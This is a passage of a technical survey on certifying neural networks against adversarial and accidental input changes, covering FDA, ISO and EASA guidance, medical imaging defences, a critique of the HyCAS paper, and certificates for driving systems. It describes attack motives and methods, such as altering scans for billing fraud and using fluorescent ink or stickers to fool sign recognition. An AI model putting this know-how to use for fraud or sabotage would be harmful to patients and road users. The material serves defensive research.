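In January 2025 the FDA published non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal 2027. The draft describes "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to cause wrong classifications. It suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict checks on input data, and explain how they handle any resulting loss of accuracy.

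The draft's minimum security tests are fuzz testing, which feeds malformed data to the software, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. A manufacturer could carry out both without searching for an adversarial example. A scan altered within a small radius is still a well-formed file, so it would probably pass the input checks. However, the draft recommends that manufacturers explain why their tests suit the model's risks, which gives reviewers a reason to ask for attack results.

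The recommendations on clinical accuracy are much more specific. Test data should generally come from hospitals or clinics that did not supply the training data, and manufacturers should keep the test data away from the developers. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and recommends reporting results separately for relevant groups of patients. It also describes plans for monitoring performance after release, because pre-market tests may not be enough to control the risk. These plans are optional for most devices, but the FDA can make one a condition of approval for the riskiest class.

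The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that makers of devices with software that can connect to the internet must provide "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity and plan for vulnerabilities that emerge after sale. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most by a route that requires substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. This comparison can leave out adversarial robustness, since the older device may never have been tested against attacks either.

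Reviewers may be stricter in practice than the texts suggest. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. However, its examples concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, not altered inputs.

#### Road vehicles and aviation

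ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as a camera system that fails to detect a cyclist at dusk. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer builds an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety claim to evidence from tests, analysis of the training data, and monitoring on the road. This evidence can include a proof but doesn't have to, and the specification itself is voluntary. Deliberate attacks mainly come under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

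In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects more evidence when a function affects safety more and when people rely more on its output. A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities says this evidence includes verification, robustness testing and performance monitoring. The evidence must cover the system's declared operational domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a collision avoidance network, these conditions could define the ranges in a property like the one above.

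EASA's AI-specific rules are still proposals. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with more technical guidance. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives for developers but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. An applicant who offers a proof of robustness may therefore not know in advance how much other testing it will replace.

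#### Bank models in the United States

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies to conventional machine learning but not to generative or agentic AI, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes three components of validation:

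- Conceptual soundness, which concerns the model's design, assumptions and data.
- Outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- Ongoing monitoring, which looks for a decline in performance as customers, products or markets change.

Resistance to attack is not one of the three. A bank could include it under any of them, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk.

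Outcomes analysis has a weakness when people are trying to fool the model. If a fraudulent payment gets past the detector and nobody complains, the bank's records show a legitimate payment, so the analysis counts the model's error as a success.

#### A standard for proofs

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, comes closest to the research described in the earlier sections. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which include the verifiers that produce certificates. It covers properties such as stability, which means that the output stays the same over a bounded set of inputs. The user chooses both the set and the property. The series sets no minimum level of robustness, and developers do not have to use a verifier unless a contract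 or regulator makes the standard compulsory.

### Whether regulators should require certificates

The main argument for requiring a certificate is that approvals last longer than attack results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. If the evidence is a failed attack, the regulator depends on the applicant's choice of attack, and a better one may appear a year after approval. Tramèr and colleagues found better attacks on thirteen defences after they were published. No later attack within the perturbation set can overturn a valid certificate.

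DO-333, a supplement to the standard for airborne software, allows but does not require applicants to use formal proofs in place of some tests. It concerns programs with written requirements, which an image classifier largely lacks.

The main argument against a requirement is its cost to people whom nobody is attacking. Let a be the share of inputs that someone attacks, c the clean accuracy that the defence gives up, g the accuracy that it gains on attacked inputs, and w the cost of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error. The defence reduces total harm if:

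a · w · g > (1 − a) · c

In CTBench's results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, certified training with MTL-IBP lowers clean accuracy by 12.45 points and guarantees 64.41% accuracy on attacked images, while PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.60 points and reaches 72.41% under attack. The table shows what share of the inputs someone would have to attack before each defence makes up for the clean accuracy it loses, assuming that an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong.

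| Defence | All errors equally costly (w = 1) | Errors under attack ten times as costly (w = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 16% | 1.9% |
| PGD training | 3.5% | 0.4% |

The percentages would differ for scans or loan applications, and those for PGD training are too low if a better attack exists. Still, few hospitals are likely to have one scan in fifty deliberately altered. If certified training reduced accuracy on scans as much as it does on CIFAR-10, requiring a certificate would probably harm more patients than it protected. The loss of accuracy may be much smaller for a small network with a few physical inputs.

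A requirement could also lead developers to certify whatever is easiest, such as a small ℓ2 ball around each image, even if real attackers and scanners produce quite different changes. A certificate also applies to only one version of a model, so every retrained model would need new certificates. Banks retrain fraud detectors as fraudsters adapt, and the FDA lets manufacturers agree on some future changes in advance.

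Monitoring can detect problems that nobody thought to write down, but it works only if someone discovers the errors in time. Cardholders often report a fraudulent payment within weeks. A bad loan can take a year or more to default, and a missed tumour may go unnoticed for even longer. People notice a collision immediately, but too late to protect those on board. Monitoring therefore suits fraud detection best and collision avoidance worst.

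Requiring a proof seems most reasonable for collision avoidance, where errors are deadly, the networks can be small and engineers can specify the forbidden outputs. For the other four applications, regulators would probably gain more by requiring someone other than the developer to run an adaptive attack on the model. None of these texts explicitly requires this.

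## Medical imaging

Attackers, faulty scanners and patient movement can all change a scan, but in different ways. Most robustness research on medical images concerns small worst-case changes, which only a deliberate attacker is likely to produce. The value of this research therefore depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to tamper with a scan.

### Who would alter a scan

The most plausible motive for attacking a medical imaging system is money. US clinics bill insurers by diagnosis code, and some choose whichever code pays most, a practice known as upcoding. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) predicted that insurers would start to require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they paid. A clinic could then alter an image so that the algorithm confirms an illness the patient doesn't have, and an insurer could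 alter one so that the algorithm misses a real illness, to avoid paying. Companies running drug trials might also be tempted to alter images, because regulators increasingly accept them as evidence that a treatment works.

An insurer could catch a dishonest clinic that submitted another person's scan by comparing it with earlier images of the patient named in the claim, because X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A small perturbation to the patient's own scan leaves the identifying features in place, so this comparison would not expose it. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that borderline cases are the safest to alter, since specialists already disagree about them.

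They showed that such attacks work on three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. PGD succeeded both with and without access to the model under attack. They expected attacks to transfer easily between medical models because most developers fine-tune the same few networks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for such transfer on four medical datasets. However, the networks it tested were trained on everyday photographs and never fine-tuned on scans, so the rates do not show how often an attack would change a diagnosis.

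The argument about fraud later shifted from images to insurance claims, the focus of *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). According to Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), most machine learning in health care at the time was processing claims inside insurance companies, not diagnosing patients. A clinic can attack such a system by finding a combination of truthful billing codes that pays unusually well, which no defence for images would prevent. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

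Sabotage is also possible. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that imaging systems had the most security issues of any connected medical devices in use. But an intruder could replace the whole scan instead of subtly altering it, so billing fraud is a better reason to defend against small perturbations.

### A change of hospital

Accidental changes affect far more scans than attackers do. Patients move and breathe, X-ray detectors produce random noise, and the magnetic field in an MRI scanner is uneven. Hospitals also differ in their equipment and procedures. Developers often do not test for these differences. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 516 studies of diagnostic AI, which found that fewer than 6% included validation on outside data.

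Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether robustness holds on images from a new hospital. They trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals, then tested them on images from another, using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the original and altered images.

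| Training | Clean, training hospitals | Clean, new hospital | Under attack, training hospitals | Under attack, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Clean and PGD images | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

At new hospitals, the adversarially trained networks lost only 3 or 4 percentage points of clean accuracy but 18 to 22 points of accuracy under attack. A developer who tested robustness only at the original hospitals would have badly overestimated it elsewhere, and would have had little reason to suspect this from the clean accuracy.

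Certified accuracy from randomised smoothing also fell on images from the new hospital. The drop was four times as large as when the team trained on three of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth. A certificate for an image from the new hospital is as valid as any other, since it concerns that image alone, but a smaller share of images receive one.

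### Random changes instead of the worst one

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the worst case is a poor guide to ordinary clinical use. They measure how likely a model is to answer correctly after a random change. For an image x with the correct label y, probabilistic robustness is:

R(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), where δ is drawn at random from a chosen distribution

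Probabilistic robustness is the share of permitted perturbations δ that cause no error, whereas worst-case robustness requires that none of them cause one. The two can differ greatly. The three-pixel model from the earlier sections is not robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04, because one corner of the cube of permitted perturbations changes its answer. If each pixel instead moves by a random amount within the same limits, the answer changes about once in 384 tries, so the model's probabilistic robustness is about 99.7%.

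The experiments used PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. It belongs to MedMNIST v2, a widely used collection of medical image sets. The team tested two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, under six kinds of corruption, including these:

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brightness, one direction | 62.8% | 67.9% |
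| Brightness, other direction | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unchanged images correctly, so motion blur made it misclassify roughly half of the images it would otherwise have got right. Producing this blur required no adversarial search. The blur also changes far more of the image than most certificates cover, so a network could have high certified accuracy and still fail this test.

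A probabilistic score is easy to estimate, because an evaluator needs only random samples and can attach a confidence interval. If 3,000 random changes cause no error, the true error rate under that distribution is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the result depends on the distribution, so someone has to decide how much blur is realistic, and a clinic with an older scanner may see more of it. The score also doesn't measure safety against an attacker, who will look for the one change in 384 that causes an error. A hospital worried mainly about its equipment should prefer this measure, and an insurer worried about fraud should prefer a worst-case measure.

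### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training might help with both problems if it made a network rely on features that survive any small change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, investigated which features medical classifiers use. They call a feature non-robust if it helps to predict the diagnosis but a tiny perturbation can make it point to another one. To isolate such features, they did the following:

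1. They trained a network on a medical dataset in the ordinary way.
2. They altered each training image that it classified correctly, within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, so that the network chose a random other class.
3. They relabelled the altered image with that class. To a specialist, the new dataset would look like the old one with the wrong labels.
4. They trained a second network on the relabelled images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

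The second network could do better than chance only by using the patterns added in step 2. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.2% on PathMNIST (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Patterns that people cannot recognise evidently carry a lot of diagnostic information.

Adversarial training discourages a network from using them. The table compares it with ordinary training on PathMNIST and on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. The corrupted images have blur, noise, contrast changes and similar faults.

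| | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, adversarial | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Corrupted images | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | about 0% | 57.5% | about 0% | 59.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 2 to 12 points across all five datasets. It improved accuracy on corrupted images in every dataset except the pneumonia set.

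These gains may not carry over to real differences between hospitals. In Alhamoud and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training did not improve clean accuracy at the new hospital, where the ordinary network scored about 2 points higher than the PGD-trained one. Mouton and colleagues used artificial corruptions and images of only 32 × 32 pixels. They also did not test adding corrupted images to the training data, which might achieve much of the same benefit with fewer resources.

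Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Their method, RTDA, trains the network to classify attacked images correctly, and also penalises it for giving different answers to the original image, an attacked version and a version with altered contrast. They compared it with adversarial training and other methods on three tasks:

- On chest X-rays, adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under strong attacks, but RTDA coped better with changes in contrast.
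- On mammograms of 1024 × 1024 pixels, RTDA was the most accurate method under attack up to a radius of 8.
- On lung ultrasound, RTDA stayed above 70% at the largest radius tested, while the most similar earlier method fell to about 30%. RTDA gave up some clean accuracy here, and never beat adversarial training under attack.

The mammogram result probably overstates robustness. Even the undefended network's accuracy stayed above 50% up to a radius of 5, but the task has two classes, so 50% is close to guessing if they are balanced. The team suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack. The size of the radius is consistent with an ℓ2 distance. If it is one, an attacker who spreads a change of 5 evenly over a million pixels alters each by only about one grey level. The attack also used only 20 PGD steps, which may be too few.

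### HyCAS

Adversarial training offers no certificate of robustness, and randomised smoothing usually does worse than adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduced HyCAS in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* to provide certified robustness and also resist ℓ∞ attacks. HyCAS limits the network's Lipschitz constant and adds random noise inside the network.

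HyCAS replaces each convolution, the basic operation of an image network, with three parallel streams. One filters out fine detail before a convolution, another uses only a convolution, and the third uses a filter with random weights. HyCAS scales each operation so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Each stream then multiplies its features by random numbers between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the original features, so it can at most double that distance (a Lipschitz constant of at most 2). HyCAS merges the streams with a weighted average.

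The team tested HyCAS on eight datasets, including ImageNet, NIH chest X-rays and HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs. The table gives its results on the X-rays and skin lesions, with each method at its best noise level. ARS, a newer form of randomised smoothing, came closest to HyCAS in certified accuracy, while CTRW, which draws some of its weights at random, came closest under attack. The attack combined two versions of Auto-PGD.

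| Dataset and test | HyCAS | Closest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, certified, ℓ2 0.5 | 61.9% | 58.4% | 3.5 |
| Chest X-rays, certified, ℓ2 1.0 | 41.4% | 34.1% | 7.3 |
| Skin lesions, certified, ℓ2 0.5 | 61.9% | 57.4% | 4.5 |
| Skin lesions, certified, ℓ2 1.0 | 38.5% | 34.6% | 3.9 |
| Chest X-rays, attacked, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Chest X-rays, attacked, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.2 |
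| Skin lesions, attacked, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 67.8% | 64.7% | 3.1 |
| Skin lesions, attacked, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 55.3% | 52.8% | 2.5 |

According to the abstract, HyCAS improves certified accuracy by up to 7.3 points and accuracy under attack by up to 3.1, although its lead under attack on chest X-rays is larger. On natural images, HyCAS led in certified accuracy by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and by 2.1 on ImageNet at radius 1.5. The appendix gives enough detail to check several of these results.

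#### Baseline scores above the smoothing ceiling

The appendix gives the usual settings, including 100,000 noisy copies. With these settings and σ = 0.25, plain smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, so its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 should be zero. The paper lists zero for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but 10.5% for skin lesions and 15.7% for chest X-rays. Certifying even one image at that radius would take about 218,000 copies, all assigned to the same class. Either the team used other settings or these two figures are wrong.

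Three newer smoothing methods also score above zero at radii from 1.0 to 1.5 with σ = 0.25, with results from 5.7% to 39.1% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They change the smoothing procedure, so their scores can't be checked against the ceiling for plain smoothing. That ceiling also doesn't contradict the 7.3-point lead, which compares scores at σ = 1, where the ceiling is 3.81. But two impossible baseline figures in the same table make that lead less credible.

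#### The ImageNet row for plain smoothing

At radius zero, the ImageNet scores for plain smoothing match those from the 2019 experiments described earlier. The scores at larger radii look wrong:

| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67.1% | 48.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57.3% | 45.9% | 36.8% | 28.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

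The ceilings are about 0.95 and 1.9, so there is no obvious reason for the scores to drop to zero at 0.5 and 1.0. The zeros would make sense if the scores belonged to radii of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and someone had entered them under headings half as large. The pattern suggests this copying error but does not prove it. If the headings are wrong in this way, plain smoothing scores 28.7% at radius 1.5 instead of zero, and HyCAS's lead over it at that radius shrinks from 32.7 points to 4.0. HyCAS's lead over ARS would stay the same.

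#### How the stack stays 2-Lipschitz

The main text states that any network built by stacking HyCAS blocks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. This does not follow from the blocks alone, because the constants of stacked layers multiply. The appendix adds that, after training, the developers multiply the blocks' constants to get a bound for the whole network, then scale down the last layer until the bound is 2.

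Rescaling is legitimate, but it shrinks the gaps between class scores by the same factor. HyCAS certifies a radius of one quarter of the gap between the top two scores. In the earlier example of ten blocks, the bound was 1,024, so the last layer would shrink by a factor of 512. A radius of 1 would need a gap of 4 after rescaling, or 2,048 before it. The networks in the experiments have 50 or 110 layers, so unless most blocks have constants well below 2, the certified radius would be too small to be useful in practice.

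The proof also has a gap. It covers only the merging of the streams, but the main formula for a block then adds random noise once more, which could double distances again and raise the block's constant to 4. If the program uses 2 as the constant for such a block, the bound is too low and the certificate may be false. The appendix's training procedure omits the extra noise, so readers would have to check the released code to see which version the team used.

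#### Two certificates for two classifiers

HyCAS can also issue an ordinary smoothing certificate. The algorithm in the appendix computes both certificates and returns the answer with the larger radius. But each certificate applies to a different classifier, and the larger radius does not cover a system that switches between them.

Suppose the smoothed vote on a scan is "healthy" with a radius of 1.0, and the network's own answer is also "healthy" but with a radius of 0.2. If an attacker moves the scan by 0.7, the vote is still "healthy", but its radius may be only 0.3. The network's answer may change to "tumour", with a radius of up to 0.5. The algorithm can then return "tumour", even though the attacker stayed within the certified distance of 1.0.

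Elsewhere in the appendix, Dhar and colleagues describe reporting the two radii separately, and in another place, using only the certificate based on score gaps. Either approach would avoid the problem, but the results tables give a single figure, so a reader cannot tell which classifier the 41.4% on chest X-rays belongs to.

#### The attacks on HyCAS

The reported accuracy under attack is probably too high. Dhar and colleagues held the network's random noise fixed while building each adversarial example, and drew fresh noise for each test image. They did not average the gradient over many draws, although they note that attacks which do so have often defeated earlier random defences. This makes it hard to interpret their result that an attack at 8/255 lowered accuracy on chest X-rays only from 89.5% to 88.6%.

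HyCAS also has identical scores under Auto-PGD and plain PGD on all four medical datasets and at both radii, down to the standard deviations. Most of its rivals do worse under Auto-PGD, so one set of results may have been copied into the other table by mistake. The lead of 3.1 points on skin lesions is smaller than either method's standard deviation of about 3.4 points over five runs. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear nearly one time in five.

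The design of HyCAS may still be good. In a CIFAR-10 test that added its components one at a time, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose at every step, from 32.4% to 44.3%. But the claimed gains need to be retested with corrected baselines, one clearly defined certificate and an attack that averages over the noise. HyCAS also takes about 15 times as much computation as an ordinary network. At 68 milliseconds per run, a certificate from 100,000 runs would take almost two hours if they were done one at a time.

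### Certifying the confidence score

Doctors may also rely on how confident a model is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence. An attacker could do harm by changing only the confidence, not the diagnosis, so that an urgent case looks doubtful. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) tried to limit how much an attack can worsen calibration.

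CalCErt sorts images into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. For any change within an ℓ2 radius R, it bounds the difference between the two by a sum:

difference ≤ difference on clean images + sampling error + L · R

L is an estimate of how fast the confidence can change as the image changes. The sampling error for a bin of m images is √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), with α = 0.05, which is about 0.096 for 200 images. If confidence and accuracy in that bin differ by 0.03 on clean images, L is 0.5 and R is 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.096 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.176. The model's confidence in that bin should be at most 17.6 percentage points away from its accuracy under attack.

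Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 MedMNIST tasks at R = 0.1. On the eight tasks with similar validation and test images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for the two smaller transformers, compared with less than half for simpler methods. But the bounds were loose, differing from the actual value by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, and a bound 40 points too high is of little use to a doctor. On the three tasks where the test images differed more from the validation images, the bound for a ResNet-18 held in only 23% of bins under PGD.

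CalCErt's results are better described as estimates than as certificates. The method takes L, the limit on how fast the confidence can change, from the gradient at the original image. The confidence may change faster elsewhere in the ball, and the team call this an approximation. The sampling term is also too narrow because it accounts for chance in the choice of images but not for answers that an attacker flips. In a bin near 50% confidence, a small change can flip many answers while barely affecting the confidence. The tests used particular attacks, so a stronger one could break the bound in more bins.

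### Larger scans, outlines and smaller groups of patients

Most of these experiments classify small two-dimensional images. On larger images, the same certified radius covers a smaller change per pixel when the change is spread evenly. For the mammograms described above, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 spread evenly is a quarter of one grey level per pixel. The mammogram experiment produced no certificates. Mouton and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for three-dimensional scans.

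Many medical programs perform segmentation, which means outlining a tumour or an organ instead of naming a disease. Fillioux and colleagues cite a 2023 method that certifies such outlines with randomised smoothing and diffusion models. Every pixel needs its own certificate, but dividing the allowed failure probability of α = 0.001 among a million pixels lowers the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies only from 3.81σ to about 3.53σ. The edge of the tumour, which a surgeon or radiotherapist needs to locate exactly, is harder to certify because the vote there is often close and the method may have to abstain.

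Overall accuracy can be misleading for rare diseases. If 2% of scans show a tumour, a program that calls every scan healthy has a certified accuracy of 98% but misses every tumour. Evaluators should therefore report certified sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that the model both detects and certifies. This figure is uncertain when the test set has few diseased scans. Even if the model detects and certifies all 20 test scans of a rare disease, the true share could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

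Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. A certified accuracy of 60% could mean 62% for nine tenths of patients and 42% for the rest. Developers could report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for each group, as the FDA's draft guidance recommends for clinical accuracy. Existing methods would suffice, provided the test sets record each patient's age, sex and other relevant characteristics and include enough patients from each group.

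## Driving and aviation

Robustness is harder to certify for a car's vision system than for an aircraft's collision avoidance network. A car's cameras record uncontrolled scenes, and the changes that matter most are large when measured pixel by pixel. Aircraft collision avoidance networks have so few inputs that a verifier can cover a whole range of flight situations at once.

### Why pixel distance fits a road scene badly

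Most of the certificates described so far cover a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball around an image. Ordinary changes to a road scene are far outside these balls. Take a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1:

- If the sun comes out and every value rises by 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4, about 13 times the common radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is 0.4 × √150,528 ≈ 155, whereas smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies can certify at most 3.8.
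- A sticker that covers 2% of the image and turns black pixels white has an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and an ℓ2 distance of about 55.
- Rotating the image by a few degrees moves every edge, so many pixels switch between dark and light even though a person would recognise the same sign.

A larger ℓ∞ ball does not solve the problem, because at a radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no useful classifier could be robust to that. The ℓ∞ ball suits lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, even less well. An attacker who sends false pulses adds points to the scan that have no counterparts in the original to be compared with.

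Some attacks depend on the lighting. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), the attacker paints a sign with fluorescent ink that stays invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. In low-light tests on ten recognition models, attempts to make a model misread a sign or detect a false one succeeded more than 98% of the time, and attempts to hide a sign succeeded at least 87% of the time.

### Certificates for transformations

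An alternative is to define the perturbation set by a physical change instead of a distance. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) assumes the attacker applies a known transformation, such as a rotation, and chooses only its parameter, such as the angle, from a fixed range.

For brightness, they use a version of randomised smoothing that adds one random brightness shift to all the pixels in each copy of the image. The certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p), but σ and the radius now measure brightness. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.2 × 2.33 ≈ 0.47, enough for the sunny picture above. This works because the attacker controls one number instead of 150,528. However, unlike a real camera, the formula for the transformation does not cut off values at white.

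Rotation is harder. Software has to estimate new pixel values whenever it turns an image, so two turns of 15° do not give quite the same picture as one turn of 30°. The method therefore has four steps:

1. Rotate the image to many angles across the range (556 of them in one CIFAR-10 setting).
2. Apply ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to each rotated image, which gives each one an ℓ2 radius.
3. Compute an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest image from step 1.
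4. If all the images from step 1 get the same answer and the limit is below the smallest radius, certify the whole range.

The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images. The undefended network classified 74.4% of them correctly before any change.

| Transformation | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
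| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of size, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

TSS clearly helps against changes in brightness, since its certified accuracy is far above the undefended network's accuracy under attack. Its benefit against rotation and changes of size is doubtful. The attacker has only one number to choose in these cases and can search almost the whole range, so the undefended network's accuracy under attack is probably close to its true worst-case accuracy. If so, TSS is no better than the undefended network against rotation and worse against changes of size. Li and colleagues explain that these changes alone are too weak to do much damage, while certification lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

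They also took networks defended against a mixture of blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, and tested them on pictures with artificial fog, snow, frost and other corruptions. These networks did better than undefended ones, although no certificate covers fog.

Rotating a flat picture is also simpler than moving a camera, because moving a camera changes which parts of the scene are visible. Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a benchmark that models real camera movement with detailed three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes. The best verifiers proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

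### Certificates for patches

A patch certificate assumes that the attacker can change a small area of the image in any way. One way to obtain a certificate is to classify many narrow strips of the image separately and count each result as a vote. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, a 20-pixel-wide strip starts at every column (wrapping around to the left edge if it runs off the right), and the patch is at most 32 pixels wide.

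1. The patch overlaps at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips.
2. The other 173 strips contain no altered pixels, so their votes stay the same.
3. Each of the 51 votes could move from the winner to the runner-up, which would narrow the lead by two.
4. A lead of more than 102 votes therefore guarantees the answer, whatever the patch looks like.

If the classifier labels 150 strips "stop" and 40 "speed limit", the lead is 110 and the image gets a certificate. Unlike a certificate based on random noise, this one has no chance of error. However, a narrow strip may contain too little of the sign to identify it, so accuracy on clean images is likely to fall.

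The certificate depends on the number and size of the patches. Two stickers could affect 102 strips, so the lead would have to exceed 204. Stickers also take up more pixels as the car approaches. A sticker 16 pixels wide at 40 metres is 32 pixels wide at 20 metres and 64 at 10 metres, where this certificate no longer applies. A developer can reduce this problem by cropping the sign from the image, enlarging the crop to a standard size, and defining the largest patch as a share of the sign.

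### Stickers on stop signs

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) reports an early experiment on how well defences built for small pixel changes work against stickers. The experiment used 40 images of stop signs and added the stickers digitally, which left out practical difficulties such as printing and viewing angle. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

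Most adversarially trained networks did at best slightly better than the undefended one. The best of them, trained on gradually larger ℓ∞ changes up to 16/255, had less than 50% accuracy under the stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing reached slightly more than 60%, nearly 40 percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered signs. With only 40 signs, these figures are rough; the 95% confidence interval around 60% is about 43% to 75%.

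In a second experiment, the attacker put adversarial patterns on the frames of a person's glasses to fool face recognition. This time smoothing did worse than adversarial training. Its accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, while the best adversarially trained network ended below 40%. Neither defence was therefore reliably better against physical attacks. Wu and colleagues found that both defences did much better against the small pixel changes they were designed for, which suggests that they failed mainly because the physical attacks did not fit that threat model.

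"Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification" proposes training the network on images in which an attack has placed a rectangle with arbitrary contents at a position chosen to cause misclassification. The paper reports high robustness to the physical attacks it studied, but it does not provide a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within a specified limit can succeed.

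Commercial systems are harder to attack because outsiders cannot inspect the networks. Attackers usually develop an adversarial example on a public model and hope it also works on the commercial one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) treats this as the most practical threat model. It distinguishes hiding attacks, which make a real sign undetectable, from appearing attacks, which cause a false detection.

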